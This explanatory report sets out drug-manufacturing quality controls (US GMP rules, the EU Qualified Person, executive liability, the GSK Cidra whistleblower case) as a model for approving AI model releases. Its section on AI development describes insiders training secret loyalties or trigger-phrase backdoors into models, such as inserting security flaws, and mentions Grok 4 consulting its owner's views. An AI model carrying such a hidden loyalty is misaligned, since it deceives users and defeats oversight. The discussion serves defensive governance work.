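# Independent quality units in drug manufacturing as a precedent for AI model release

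## How a drug batch is released, and why AI developers are compared with drug makers

A quality unit is the part of a drug manufacturer that decides whether the firm may use a material, follow a procedure or sell a batch. A batch is a defined quantity of a drug from one production cycle, and the firm releases or rejects it as a whole. The unit's staff are company employees, but the law gives them, and not production managers, the power to reject any batch, even one that was expensive to make or that the sales department badly wants.

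This power is one part of good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally binding rules on how firms make, test, record and release medicines. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes those rules and inspects plants against them. For most drugs, the firm's own quality unit reviews each batch before it goes on sale, and no government official does. FDA inspectors periodically check whether the unit is doing its job.

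Companies that train AI models face a similar decision. They build a product in stages, from more data than anyone could read, and then someone inside the company decides that it can be released. If an insider has tampered with the product, that decision may be the last chance to stop it. This is why AI developers are compared with drug makers, which have given such decisions to a separate unit for decades.

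### One batch, from delivery to shipment

The US rules for finished drugs are in Part 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which lawyers cite as "21 CFR 211", followed by a point and the section number. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the code, publishes them as *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978). A tablet plant that follows these rules works roughly like this.

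Suppose a truck delivers forty drums of active ingredient. Under sections 211.80 and 211.82, staff check the containers for damage, broken seals and wrong labels, and give the lot a code used to track it through the plant. The drums then go into quarantine, and nobody may use them until the quality unit releases them. Every lot must be marked with its status as quarantined, approved or rejected.

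Section 211.84 governs how the material is tested and then approved or rejected. The plant takes representative samples, and the number of drums it opens depends on factors such as the supplier's past record and how much the material varies. It must itself run at least one identity test to confirm that the drums hold the substance named on them. For purity, strength and quality, it may accept the supplier's report of analysis if it checks at intervals that the supplier's results are reliable. In the eCFR text, a lot that meets its specifications "may be approved", while a lot that does not "shall be rejected". On a plain reading, the quality unit can hold back material that passed every test but cannot release material that failed one.

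Workers make the product from a master record, which is its approved recipe. One person prepares and signs the record, and a second independently checks and signs it. When workers weigh out the ingredients, section 211.101 requires a second person to examine each container and confirm that the quality unit released the material, the weight matches the batch record and the label is correct. One worker adds each ingredient to the batch and another verifies the addition. Automated equipment can replace one of the two people, but a person must still check the work.

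Testing starts before there is a finished tablet. Section 211.110 lists in-process checks a plant might need, such as how much the tablets vary in weight, how long they take to disintegrate, and whether the ingredients are evenly mixed. The quality unit approves or rejects the half-made material at points such as the end of a major phase, and rejected material is quarantined so that nobody uses it in the next step by mistake. At the end of each phase, staff also compare the actual yield with the yield expected from the ingredients. A yield above the permitted range counts as a discrepancy, just as a shortfall does, because a batch with too many tablets may contain something that nobody recorded.

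All of this goes into the batch record, the complete account of how the plant made and tested one batch. Section 211.188 sets out its contents:

- the dates of each significant step, and the equipment and production lines
- the specific lot of every ingredient, with its weight
- laboratory results, samples taken and yields
- specimens or copies of the labels
- the people who performed each significant step, and those who supervised or checked it
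- any investigation

Staff must document their work as they do it. Under section 211.68, only authorized personnel may change electronic master records.

A deviation is any departure from the approved procedure or specification, such as running a mixer for forty minutes when the recipe gives thirty. Staff must record and justify it. If a discrepancy remains unexplained, or if the batch or an ingredient fails a specification, section 211.192 requires a thorough investigation, even if the batch has already left the plant. The investigators must also look at other batches of the same drug, and at other drugs, that may share the fault. They must record their conclusions and what the firm did about them.

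The finished tablets go back into quarantine. Under section 211.165, a laboratory tests every batch against its final specifications, including the identity and strength of each active ingredient. The plant must reject any batch that fails. It may reprocess the batch only with the quality unit's approval, and the reprocessed material must also pass. As a narrow exception, short-lived radioactive drugs may ship before sterility testing is complete, because they would decay during the wait.

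Even after a batch passes its tests, 211.192 requires the quality unit to review and approve the production and control records before the batch ships, to determine whether the plant followed its approved procedures. The firm keeps a reserve sample of at least twice the amount needed to repeat most of the tests, generally until a year after the expiry date. It also keeps distribution records so it can trace and recall each lot.

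### The text of section 211.22

The quality unit's authority over this whole sequence comes from a single four-paragraph section of the eCFR, *Responsibilities of quality control unit*. "Quality control unit" is the term in the US rules for finished drugs, but industry and the FDA now mostly use "quality unit".

Paragraph (a) gives the unit the "responsibility and authority" to approve or reject all ingredients, containers, closures, in-process materials, packaging, labeling and finished drugs. A firm would therefore break the rule if it made its quality staff answerable for bad batches but left the decision to someone else. The unit also has authority to review production records to make sure that no errors occurred or that any errors were fully investigated. It must also approve or reject drugs that another company makes under contract, so a firm cannot avoid the decision by outsourcing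 production.

Paragraph (b) requires that the unit have adequate laboratory facilities available to it for testing and approving everything on that list. Without them, the unit would have to rely on what production staff told it.

Under paragraph (c), the unit approves or rejects all procedures and specifications that affect the identity, strength, quality and purity of the drug. This power may be as important as the power to reject batches, because whoever sets the specification decides in advance what counts as a failure. If production could loosen the limits by itself, it could get a bad batch released without disputing the unit's decision.

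Paragraph (d) requires the firm to write down the unit's responsibilities and procedures and to follow them. An inspector can therefore fault a plant for ignoring its own procedure without having to show that the procedure was the best one or that any patient was harmed.

Part 211 does not use the word "independent" or specify whom the head of the quality unit reports to, who appoints that person or who can dismiss them. It also has no procedure for an override, meaning a decision by someone senior to go ahead despite the reviewer's objection. Overrides are still forbidden, because shipping a batch without the unit's approval breaks 211.192. But a manager who cannot lawfully overrule the head of quality may still be able to replace that person or make the job unpleasant.

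### Where the rules state independence

For finished drugs in the United States, the clearest statement of the quality unit's independence is in the FDA's *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations* (2006). It is "normally expected", according to this guidance, that the development, manufacturing and quality units "will remain independent". The guidance is nonbinding. It represents the agency's current thinking, and firms may meet the regulations in other ways. The expectation is a natural inference from 211.22, because the authority to reject what production has made would be worth little if the head of production held it.

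The binding US rule that comes closest to requiring an independent quality unit is a parallel rule for medical gases such as oxygen. The eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality unit* repeats the four paragraphs of 211.22 almost word for word and adds a fifth. It allows quality staff to do other work if written controls keep that work separate from their quality duties. The other work must not interfere with those duties or subordinate them to any other unit. That last condition is a fair working definition of independence, although this rule, like 211.22, doesn't use the word.

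The word "independent" appears in ICH Q7, the international standard for active ingredients, the raw drug substances that go into tablets and injections. ICH is the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and industry agree on common technical standards. The European Union uses the text of Q7 as Part II of its GMP guide, the European Commission's *Basic Requirements for Active Substances used as Starting Materials* (2014). Section 2 calls for a quality unit "that is independent of production" and whose main responsibilities should not be delegated.

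The FDA's *Q7 Good Manufacturing Practice Guidance for Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients* (2018), which answers questions from users of the standard, explains that the standard calls for independence to prevent conflicts of interest and keep quality decisions unbiased. ICH had agreed the answers three years earlier. Whoever makes the final decision, for example on releasing a batch, should have no responsibilities for production. This is a modest demand, since the decision-maker still works for the company. Other people may draw the samples and run the tests, and other departments may even release raw materials, provided that the quality unit set up the system and oversees it. Only the quality unit may release the finished ingredient.

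For finished medicines in Europe, Chapter 1 of the EU guide, the European Commission's *Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2013), defines quality control and makes senior management ultimately responsible for an effective quality system. It also bars the sale of any batch before a Qualified Person, a named individual with legal duties, has certified it. The chapter does not address the independence of the quality unit, which is stated elsewhere. The Commission and PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, consulted on a new version of the chapter in late 2025. PIC/S's *Joint Stakeholders’ Consultation on the Revision of Chapter 1* (2025) describes changes concerning risk management and the handling of knowledge.

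Two other chapters fill the gap. Under Chapter 2, the European Commission's *Personnel* (2013), the heads of production and quality control "must be independent from each other", and the head of quality control approves or rejects materials and products "as he sees fit". Under Chapter 6, the European Commission's *Quality Control* (2014), independence from production is "fundamental", and the quality control department should be independent of all others, with adequate resources and at least one laboratory at its head's disposal. Together, the two chapters go further than the American text because they give independence to a specific post, the head of quality control, as well as to the function.

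Very small firms get some relief. Q7 allows the quality unit to be a single person if the size of the organization warrants it. The unit is still independent because that person does not run production. The FDA's 2006 guidance goes further and allows one person to perform both production and quality functions "in very limited circumstances." That person remains accountable for all the controls, and the FDA recommends that another qualified individual, with no part in production, periodically review the quality work. This allowance was a late addition, with wording taken from an earlier draft on drugs for Phase 1 trials, the first and smallest stage of testing in people. In BioPharm International's *Manufacturing Quality Systems Guidance Spurs Improvement*, Joe Famulare, then acting deputy director of the agency's compliance office, described it as an attempt to strike a balance, given that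 the rules emphasize a separate unit.

### How a drug can pass its tests and still be illegal

In the winter of 1940–41, the Winthrop Chemical Company shipped tablets of sulfathiazole, an early antibacterial drug, that contained phenobarbital, a sedative. Nearly 300 people died or were injured. The FDA responded by pressing manufacturers for much tighter control of production, and the later GMP rules grew out of those demands.

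Good manufacturing practice (GMP) acquired legal force in 1962, when Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in response to thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. The amendments are best known for requiring proof that a drug works, but they also widened the legal meaning of "adulterated". The older grounds in the statute, such as filth or incorrect strength, mostly concern defects in the drug itself. Since 1962 a drug has also counted as adulterated if the methods, facilities or controls used to produce it do not conform to current GMP. The FDA issued the first GMP regulations in 1963 and rewrote them in 1978. The section on the quality control unit dates from that rewrite, which the FDA described in its 2006 guidance as the last major revision.

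A drug batch is legally adulterated if it ships before the quality unit has reviewed its record, even if every tablet is perfect. Selling that batch across state lines is an offense, and the government does not have to find a defective tablet to prove it.

There is a practical reason for this as well as a legal one. Many laboratory tests destroy the sample, so a plant can test only a few tablets from a large batch. If one tablet in a thousand contained the wrong ingredient, a laboratory that tested twenty at random would miss the fault about 98 times in 100, and one that tested three hundred would still miss it about three times in four. Tests also detect only what somebody thought to test for. The FDA says in its guidance that "testing alone cannot be relied on to ensure product quality". The batch record gives the quality unit evidence about the tablets that no one tested. A false record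 is therefore serious even when the drug is good, because it removes most of the grounds for believing that the drug is good.

Congress has since amended the statute to state explicitly that good manufacturing practice includes oversight and controls over manufacture to ensure quality. The FDA cites this clause in its 2018 answers to explain that a firm may delegate tasks to a consultant but not the ultimate responsibility for quality.

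The FDA can respond to failings at a plant with increasingly severe measures, three of which appear often in accounts of quality failures. A Form 483 lists the objectionable conditions that inspectors observed, and they give it to the plant at the end of an inspection. It is not the agency's final judgment. A warning letter is a published notice from the FDA that a firm is breaking the law and must respond. A consent decree is a court-approved settlement that binds a firm to specified changes under continuing supervision.

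### How developers make an AI model, and what an insider could do

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. The developer starts with random weights and adjusts them through training rather than writing them by hand.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights after each passage so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. This gives the model broad knowledge but no very settled way of behaving. Post-training then shapes its behavior. The model trains on sample conversations that show good answers, on ratings of its own answers from people or other models, and on tasks that a program can score. These datasets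 are far smaller, and each example can have more influence on how the finished model acts. Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Staff can test a checkpoint, train it further, go back to it if a later stage goes badly, or deploy it to users.

At any of these points, a person with access could change what the model learns. The worry that has drawn the most attention is that someone could train a secret loyalty into the model, meaning a disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group without the knowledge of users, auditors or most of the developer's staff. The beneficiary might be a government, a company or one of the developer's own executives.

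A narrow loyalty of this kind might make a model perform one fixed act when a certain phrase appears, such as inserting a known security flaw into software. A model with a broader loyalty might look for chances to help its hidden principal in every conversation and choose its own means. The potential harm grows as people hand over more work to models, which already write production code, run on classified military networks, and do part of the work of building later models. A model with such a loyalty might pass it on to the models it helps build.

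Insiders are best placed to do this. Senior engineers and executives can reach the training systems and may be able to bypass monitoring, and a foreign intelligence service could recruit an employee with the same access. Later training may erode the loyalty, so an attacker has reason to tamper close to release. The tampering might also cause odd behavior in areas the attacker didn't intend to affect, which could expose it. Experiments so far have given mixed results on whether a reviewer could find a well-hidden loyalty by testing the model.

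In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was looking up Musk's stated views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. Favoritism of this sort might look similar from outside, though this case may not have been deliberate. xAI said that it had not intended the behavior and that it arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Many lesser faults are accidental, such as when someone loads the wrong version of a data set or a script drops half the examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. A reviewer who checked what went into a model and who had worked on it could catch these errors as well as sabotage.

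The proposed analogy matches drug manufacturing to AI development step by step. Ingredients correspond to data lots, which are fixed, identified sets of training data that someone can approve or reject as a whole. The master record corresponds to the approved plan for a training run, and a deviation corresponds to any departure from that plan. A batch corresponds to a checkpoint, and the batch record corresponds to a provenance record, a tamper-resistant account of where the data or checkpoint came from and what people did to it. Shipment corresponds to deployment. A checkpoint would stay in quarantine until it was deployed, and staff could test it there but not put it to use. The quality unit corresponds to a body inside the developer that could reject any data lot or checkpoint and would have no responsibility for training or selling the model.

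## The European Qualified Person: one named individual certifies each batch

21 CFR 211.22 leaves the decision on a batch to a department, but European law also requires one named individual, the Qualified Person, to certify the batch. The role dates from 1975, and the rules now in force are in *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001). A company needs a Qualified Person to get a license to manufacture medicines, and article 48 requires it to have at least one "permanently and continuously" at its disposal.

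The directive requires little independence. Under the same article, a license holder who has the right qualifications may take on the role personally, so the owner of a small firm could certify the firm's own batches. The separation between production and quality control comes from Chapter 2 of the EU's GMP guide. The directive adds a legal duty on an individual as well as on the company.

### Who may serve

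The European Parliament and Council set minimum qualifications for the Qualified Person in article 49. The person normally needs a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. The course must cover twelve basic subjects, from organic chemistry to toxicology, and anyone whose degree left some out must prove adequate knowledge of them. The person also needs at least two years' experience with licensed manufacturers, analyzing medicines and doing the other checks that ensure their quality. A longer degree can shorten that period. Article 50 made an exception for people who were already doing the job when the role was new.

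A company therefore can't give the job to whichever manager is most likely to agree with it. But a degree and two years in a laboratory don't prepare anyone to judge every kind of drug. Britain's *QP Code of Practice* (2025) requires Qualified Persons to decline to certify product types that they lack the experience or knowledge to judge. Someone who moves to another company should not certify anything there before getting to know its products, technologies and quality system. Britain kept the role when it left the EU, and its professional bodies for pharmacy, biology and chemistry jointly maintain the code.

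### What the signature covers

The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the GMP guide, gives the detailed instructions. The Qualified Person certifies that the batch complies with GMP and with its marketing authorization. This authorization is the official approval to sell the drug, and it also fixes how and where the company makes and tests it. The company holding the authorization keeps ultimate responsibility for the drug's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime, while the Qualified Person is responsible for each batch.

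The Qualified Person must see to only three things personally: that the manufacturing license permits the certification, that the company has met any additional national requirements, and that the certification is in the register. The annex then lists 21 further points that the Qualified Person must secure but may delegate to trained staff or outside firms. They include:

- a documented supply chain for the active ingredient and the finished drug
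- audits of the sites that make and test them, with reports the Qualified Person can consult
- ingredients and packaging that match the marketing authorization
- complete batch records, endorsed by the appropriate staff
- validated processes and trained personnel
- test results within the registered specification
- investigations that have gone far enough to support certification
- no continuing complaint, investigation or recall that would rule out certification

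The annex states that the Qualified Person will have to rely on the company's quality system and should have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". In a large plant, the person who signs may never have seen the tablets, and the signature is mainly a judgment that other people's checks are trustworthy.

A drug made at several sites can need several Qualified Persons. Every EU site that carries out a manufacturing step must have at least one, who confirms that the work there met the rules. The person who certifies the finished batch can take responsibility for everything or share it with the others under a written agreement. That agreement should state who assesses the impact of deviations, because otherwise each Qualified Person could assume another had done it.

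The Qualified Person must also ensure that a laboratory inside the EU has fully analyzed each imported batch, unless the EU has a suitable agreement with the exporting country. The company may take the samples at the foreign plant, but it must first audit the arrangement and compare them with samples taken after importation. It must also keep randomly testing samples from arriving shipments. These checks guard against a foreign plant sending good samples with a bad shipment.

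Until certification, the batch stays at the manufacturing site or travels under quarantine to another approved site. The company needs physical or electronic safeguards to keep it out of saleable stock. The register must remain open to inspectors for at least five years, so they can find out years later who certified a batch.

### When something unexpected goes wrong

Suppose a power cut stops a mixer for an hour mid-batch. The plant has departed from its approved process, but the tablets later pass every test. The European Commission allows a Qualified Person to consider certifying such a batch if the ingredients, packaging and product all meet their registered specifications. The company should investigate thoroughly and correct the root cause. It must assess the risk and conclude that any effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible. It should consider adding the batch to its stability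 program, which stores samples and retests them as they age. Biological medicines need more caution, because a small change in the process can affect them in unexpected ways.

This route covers only unexpected deviations. A company that wants to make a deviation permanent may need to apply for a change to its marketing authorization. The route also does not cover a batch that failed a registered specification, so in that respect the European rule is as strict as the American one.

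Commercial pressure probably matters most in the cases between these limits. The Qualified Person has nothing to decide when a test fails, but has to judge whether an effect is "negligible". People who want the batch shipped may have written the investigation on which that judgment depends.

### What the 2026 reform changes

The EU has just replaced the directive with Directive (EU) 2026/2649. Parliament gave final approval on 25 November 2026, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a research network for children's medicines. The new directive enters into force on 23 December, but most of its provisions apply only from December 2028, so companies still work mainly under the 2001 rules until then.

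The new law seems to keep the basic design. A February 2026 compromise text that the Council of the EU circulated during the negotiations still requires a Qualified Person to certify each batch, though the final law may differ in detail. The draft would require the person to live and work in the EU, and would make both the company and the Qualified Person responsible for ensuring that the person's experience suits the products. It appears to accept degrees in more fields, such as chemical engineering and biotechnology, and to count experience of manufacturing and supply chains as well as laboratory work. *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, a trade commentary on the provisional deal, nevertheless judged that the new conditions bring no "real relief" to companies.

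The largest addition concerns decentralized manufacturing, in which a central site oversees production steps at other locations. The Qualified Person at the central site would supervise the others and audit them regularly, including in person. The Council of the EU text would require the central site to have resources in proportion to the number of sites and their activity. One person's certification would still depend on work in more places.

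### What protects the signer, and what the signer can lose

A Qualified Person is usually an employee of the company that wants the batch released. Some, especially at small firms, are contractors, who may be easier to replace. Under the *QP Code of Practice*, however, Qualified Persons owe duties to patients and the regulator as well as to the employer. If managers press for a signature, the Qualified Person can get confidential advice from a professional body, which can arrange a conversation with an experienced colleague. The code recommends telling the employer first where possible. The Qualified Person may also consult the local inspector outside a formal inspection.

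The law also gives Qualified Persons some help. Companies must provide them with what they need to do the job, and must tell the regulator immediately if they replace one unexpectedly, a rule in the 2001 directive that the Council of the EU text keeps. An inspector who learns that a Qualified Person left in the week of a disputed batch has good reason to ask whether the dispute was the cause. But the rule requires only notice and does not give the person a right to keep the job.

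The professional standing that helps a Qualified Person refuse a batch also exposes them to penalties. Member states must enforce a Qualified Person's duties through administrative measures or a professional code, and they may suspend the person as soon as proceedings begin. British regulators can remove the person's name from a manufacturing license, and the professional bodies can remove it from their registers. The Royal Society of Chemistry (2022), which keeps one of these registers, can expel a member in a serious case. Any of these penalties could end a career, whereas a manager who only urged the release may have no professional registration to lose.

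Under the *QP Code of Practice*, a Qualified Person who certifies a batch without ensuring that the relevant tests and checks were done commits misconduct, even if the failure was unintentional. The Code also advises Qualified Persons to carry professional indemnity insurance. Criminal liability depends on national law.

It is unclear how often anyone has used these powers. The code cites no disciplinary or criminal cases, and the penalties may deter less than their wording suggests if regulators seldom impose them.

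### The American route: liability for executives

The United States has no equivalent of the Qualified Person for ordinary drugs. But under two Supreme Court decisions, its courts can hold individuals criminally liable for a violation they had the power to prevent, even if they signed nothing.

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. The company had shipped misbranded and adulterated drugs across state lines, and a jury convicted Dotterweich but not the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, although nobody had proved that he knew anything was wrong. The majority accepted that this could be hard on individuals, but reasoned that Congress had preferred to place the risk on people who could at least find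 out about the conditions in their business, because the public could not protect itself. The dissenters objected to criminal punishment without personal fault.

*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to a much larger organization. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to Park about them. A later inspection found improvements but also fresh signs of rodents. Park said he had given the problem to subordinates he trusted and could have done nothing more constructive. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction 6–3.

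*Park* requires the government to show that the defendant's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that the defendant failed to do so. Defendants can argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation, but having delegated the task is not a sufficient defense. A first offense of this kind is a misdemeanor with a maximum of one year in prison. Intent to defraud or an earlier conviction can make it a felony.

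The doctrine is still in use. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company whose eggs caused a large salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor, and the government accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated.

For drug makers, this liability extends well beyond contaminated products. A batch shipped without the quality unit's review is legally adulterated, so an executive who had the authority to stop the shipment could in principle face charges.

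### The certifier or the executive

The European system holds a specialist responsible for a particular decision. The American doctrine can also hold the head of quality responsible, along with more senior people who never looked at the batch record. This matters because bad batches often result from senior executives' decisions about how many people work in the laboratory, how quickly the plant must run and whether to replace old equipment. A Qualified Person can refuse to certify a batch but usually can't set the budget that shapes those decisions.

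However, *Park* does not require anyone to make a decision before a batch ships. Prosecutors decide whether to bring a case only after a violation, and an executive may reasonably expect that they won't. The European signature is required for every batch, so a Qualified Person can stop a batch before any patient receives it by refusing to sign.

A single signer also makes it harder to spread the blame. When a committee approves something, each member can point to the others, and it may be hard to establish later who had doubts. With a Qualified Person, the register shows who certified the batch. Someone who could lose a professional registration also has more reason to read the investigation carefully, and can cite that risk when a manager presses for a quick signature.

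But a Qualified Person's name in a register does not prove that they understood the batch. Because 21 points can be delegated, an honest Qualified Person can certify a batch based on false records. The signature then identifies whom to discipline, but it has not protected the patient. More personal liability would not solve this unless the Qualified Person also had the time and access to check the underlying work.

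Because one person decides, anyone who wants a bad batch released also knows whom to persuade, deceive or remove. Large plants often have several Qualified Persons, so losing one does less damage, but managers may be able to seek out the most accommodating. If two Qualified Persons disagree and can't settle it, the *QP Code of Practice* directs them to senior management and suggests that the one with concerns contact a professional body or the regulator. The outside contact is the more valuable protection, because senior managers may be the ones who want the batch shipped.

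The two forms of liability can apply together. If a chief executive replaces a reluctant signer with a compliant one, the new signer is liable for the certificate. Under a rule like *Park*, the chief executive would also be liable because they had the power to prevent the violation.

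## GlaxoSmithKline's Cidra plant: quality staff without the power to stop shipments

A European company cannot sell a batch of a drug unless a Qualified Person certifies it. At GlaxoSmithKline's plant in Cidra, Puerto Rico, the quality manager who objected most strongly, Cheryl Eckard, could not block a batch by refusing to certify it. The company sent her there from its American headquarters in 2002 to help fix faults that the FDA had found. She urged her superiors to stop shipping everything the plant made, but they kept shipping, and in 2003 she lost her job. In 2010 a GlaxoSmithKline subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to a felony as part of a $750 million settlement.

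Most of what is publicly known about events inside the company comes from Eckard's lawsuit, chiefly the *Third Amended Complaint and Jury Demand* (2008), which her lawyers, Getnick & Getnick, wrote to win the case. GSK settled six days before the trial date, so no court tested her account of who knew what.

### The warning letter and the drugs awaiting approval

Cidra was GSK's most important factory and made more than 20 products worth $5.5 billion a year, according to Getnick & Getnick's *GlaxoSmithKline Pays $750 Million for Fraud on Medicaid* (2010). FDA inspectors spent about three months there in 2001 and found significant faults, including poor investigations of failed tests. The investigator recommended a warning letter, but the FDA met with GSK, accepted its response and did not send one.

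A second inspection in early 2002 ended with a Form 483, and this time a warning letter followed on 1 July. The letter cited the release of contaminated Bactroban, an antibiotic ointment often used on small children. It also cited investigations of suspect water samples that took more than five months or were never finished.

GSK was then waiting for approval of two new drugs it planned to make at Cidra, the diabetes drug Avandamet and the antibiotic Factive. The FDA told the company that it would approve neither until it had accepted GSK's response to the letter and reinspected the plant. This gave GSK a strong reason to repair the plant quickly, but it also meant that reporting any newly discovered fault could delay the approvals.

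### What Eckard found and what she asked for

In August 2002 GSK put Eckard in charge of a recovery team of just over 100 people, about three-quarters of them from the plant itself. A week later, at her request, one of the plant's own quality managers presented the problems that the inspectors had missed. Getnick & Getnick list them in the complaint:

- The plant had filed at least seven reports with the FDA that year about customers finding the wrong tablets in a bottle. It had assured the agency that the mix-ups could not have happened at Cidra, although staff had found nine similar ones there.
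- 283 investigations of production problems had passed their 30-day deadline.
- More than 20,000 pieces of manufacturing equipment urgently needed calibration, and the laboratory had no calibration program at all.
- 366 written procedures were overdue for review.

One of the mix-ups that staff caught involved a diabetes drug and an antidepressant. An internal report later traced most of these mix-ups to drums that workers had reused for a different tablet without cleaning them properly. All of this was on the quality manager's slides, so nobody had to work through falsified records to uncover it, as investigators did at the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy.

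Eckard called GSK's vice president for quality in North America that day and its senior vice president for global quality the next. She asked both to stop all shipments from Cidra, to halt production for two weeks while staff worked out which released batches were affected, and to tell the FDA about the mix-ups. In September she spoke to the head of manufacturing for North America, who, by her account, cared mostly about being ready for the October reinspection. The plant kept running, and the FDA approved Avandamet that October. Eckard alleges that the plant then disbanded the repair teams.

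The head of tablet production and packaging at Cidra took over the recovery effort, leaving Eckard in an "oversight" role. In January 2003 GSK managers told the FDA that they had completed their review of past laboratory investigations. But outside consultants had examined about 500 of those investigations and disagreed with the plant's conclusions in at least 30, which the plant had not yet reinvestigated. When Eckard learned of this and other inaccurate progress reports, she told her immediate boss that she would not take part in a cover-up, or in any more meetings with the FDA about Cidra.

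In late 2002, the plant rejected several batches of Avandamet because some tablets contained too much active ingredient and others too little. It did not begin formally investigating the cause, or the batches already sold, until about April 2003. That month Eckard suggested a possible recall, according to *United States ex rel. Cheryl Eckard v. GlaxoSmithKline*, a presentation by one of her lawyers (Skillen, 2014). She also sent seven managers a memorandum on the plant's most serious risks, but none of them replied.

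In March GSK asked for volunteers for redundancy, and Eckard expressed interest but then changed her mind. In May the human resources department told her that she was redundant. She said she did not want the package and was told she had no choice. Her lawyers say that GSK fired her for complaining, but no court decided whether it did.

GSK's own global quality auditors visited Cidra in June, after Eckard had left. They called for an immediate halt to production of Kytril, an injected anti-nausea drug for cancer patients, because of contamination. They also found that in March the plant had released another lot of Bactroban contaminated with the same microorganism that had led to a recall the year before. The audit is known mainly through Eckard's complaint, but if the complaint reports it accurately, it supports her warnings better than anything she wrote herself.

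### From the compliance department to the marshals

In July 2003 Eckard called GSK's chief executive and general counsel, but neither took the call. A secretary in the American legal department referred her to the compliance department, which opened an investigation. After a conference call with compliance staff on 27 August, Eckard concluded that they lacked the authority to change anything. She called the FDA's San Juan office the same day and talked for two to three hours. The compliance department found her claims "unsubstantiated", according to Skillen. When City A.M. raised her attempt to reach the chief executive years later, in *GSK whistleblower tried to spill the beans to boss in 2003*, the company declined to say whether the chief executive had known of it.

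The FDA disagreed. It carried out search warrants in October 2003, and its inspectors issued further Form 483s that December and in November 2004. In February 2005 GSK recalled some, but not all, of the affected lots of Avandamet and Paxil CR, a slow-release antidepressant. On 4 March, more than two and a half years after Eckard first asked GSK to stop shipping, US marshals seized both drugs at Cidra and at warehouses in Puerto Rico and Tennessee.

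Getnick & Getnick cite an FDA estimate that the seized stock was worth $2 billion. That looks high, because it would exceed a full year's sales of both drugs combined. The Taipei Times (2005) reported that Paxil CR had sales of $725 million the year before the seizure, and Avandamet far less.

Eckard's lawyers say the consent decree that followed the seizure required an independent monitor to approve every product before release, so GSK could no longer decide on its own to ship. The company resumed shipments of Paxil CR about four months after the seizure and closed the plant in 2009.

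### What the company admitted

The Department of Justice set out the settlement on 26 October 2010 in *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty & Pay $750 Million*, and described the criminal payment as a $150 million fine that includes the forfeiture. Jaensch and Fleder (2010) treat the fine and the forfeiture as separate amounts in *For Whistleblowers, Complaining to the Government Pays*.

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
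|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $140 million |
| Criminal forfeiture | $10 million |
| Civil payment to the federal government | $436.44 million |
| Civil payment to the states | up to $163.56 million |
| Total | $750 million |

Eckard received about $96 million, or 22 percent of the federal civil payment. She was also entitled to a share of what the states recovered.

SB Pharmco Puerto Rico, GlaxoSmithKline's subsidiary, pleaded guilty to one felony count of releasing adulterated Kytril, Bactroban, Paxil CR and Avandamet into interstate commerce. Skillen describes the offense as committed "with intent to defraud and mislead", which made it a felony. The parent company did not plead guilty.

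In the charging document, prosecutors alleged that Paxil CR tablets had split, so that some patients might have received a piece with no active ingredient, and that Cidra had a longstanding problem with mix-ups. The Department of Justice still described these details as allegations when it announced the plea. It likewise wrote that the government "contends" that GSK knowingly caused false claims to be submitted to public health programs, which was the basis of the civil settlement.

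Some of Eckard's accusations went well beyond the plea, including that managers had lied to the FDA and that employees had diverted rejected tablets to the black market in Latin America. GSK investigated the diversion claim and closed the case for lack of evidence, but she called the investigation inadequate. In 2011 the company paid about $41 million more to 37 states and the District of Columbia. Medical Xpress' *Glaxo pays 41 million to settle US drug quality matter* (2011) quotes GSK's statement that it admitted no wrongdoing under those jurisdictions' consumer protection laws.

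GSK was more contrite about the federal case. Its head of litigation said the company regretted running Cidra in a way that was inconsistent with GMP and had worked hard to fix the plant, which it had closed because demand for its products was falling. As evidence of GSK's commitment, he said none of its plants had received a warning letter since July 2002. This isn't very persuasive, since in that time the FDA had searched Cidra, seized its products and put it under a consent decree.

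Fox News reported that the US Attorney in Boston said no patients appeared to have been harmed. The FDA had not considered the seized tablets a significant health hazard. Still, a patient whose antidepressant didn't work would probably blame the illness or the drug rather than the factory.

### Who could have stopped the shipments

Under 21 CFR 211.22, Cidra's own quality unit could reject any batch. Eckard worked for a global quality department at headquarters, not for that unit, and by her own account she could not order a recall, suspend production or shipping, or report concerns to the FDA. According to Getnick & Getnick, the head of manufacturing and the senior vice president for global quality had ultimate authority to take those steps.

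If the complaint is right, a senior quality executive who could have halted the plant heard Eckard's recommendation the day after she first made it and did not act on it, so it would be too simple to say that production had taken the decision away from quality. Eckard also reported through quality managers rather than production managers, but that separation did not protect her job or get her advice followed.

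The separation was weaker inside the plant. In early 2003 the head of tablet production and packaging, who had already taken over the recovery effort, became director of quality. The regulations don't forbid this, but it made him responsible for judging tablets from the department he had just left, and for overdue investigations into work done while he ran it. He left in July, and his successor was the third person to hold the post that year.

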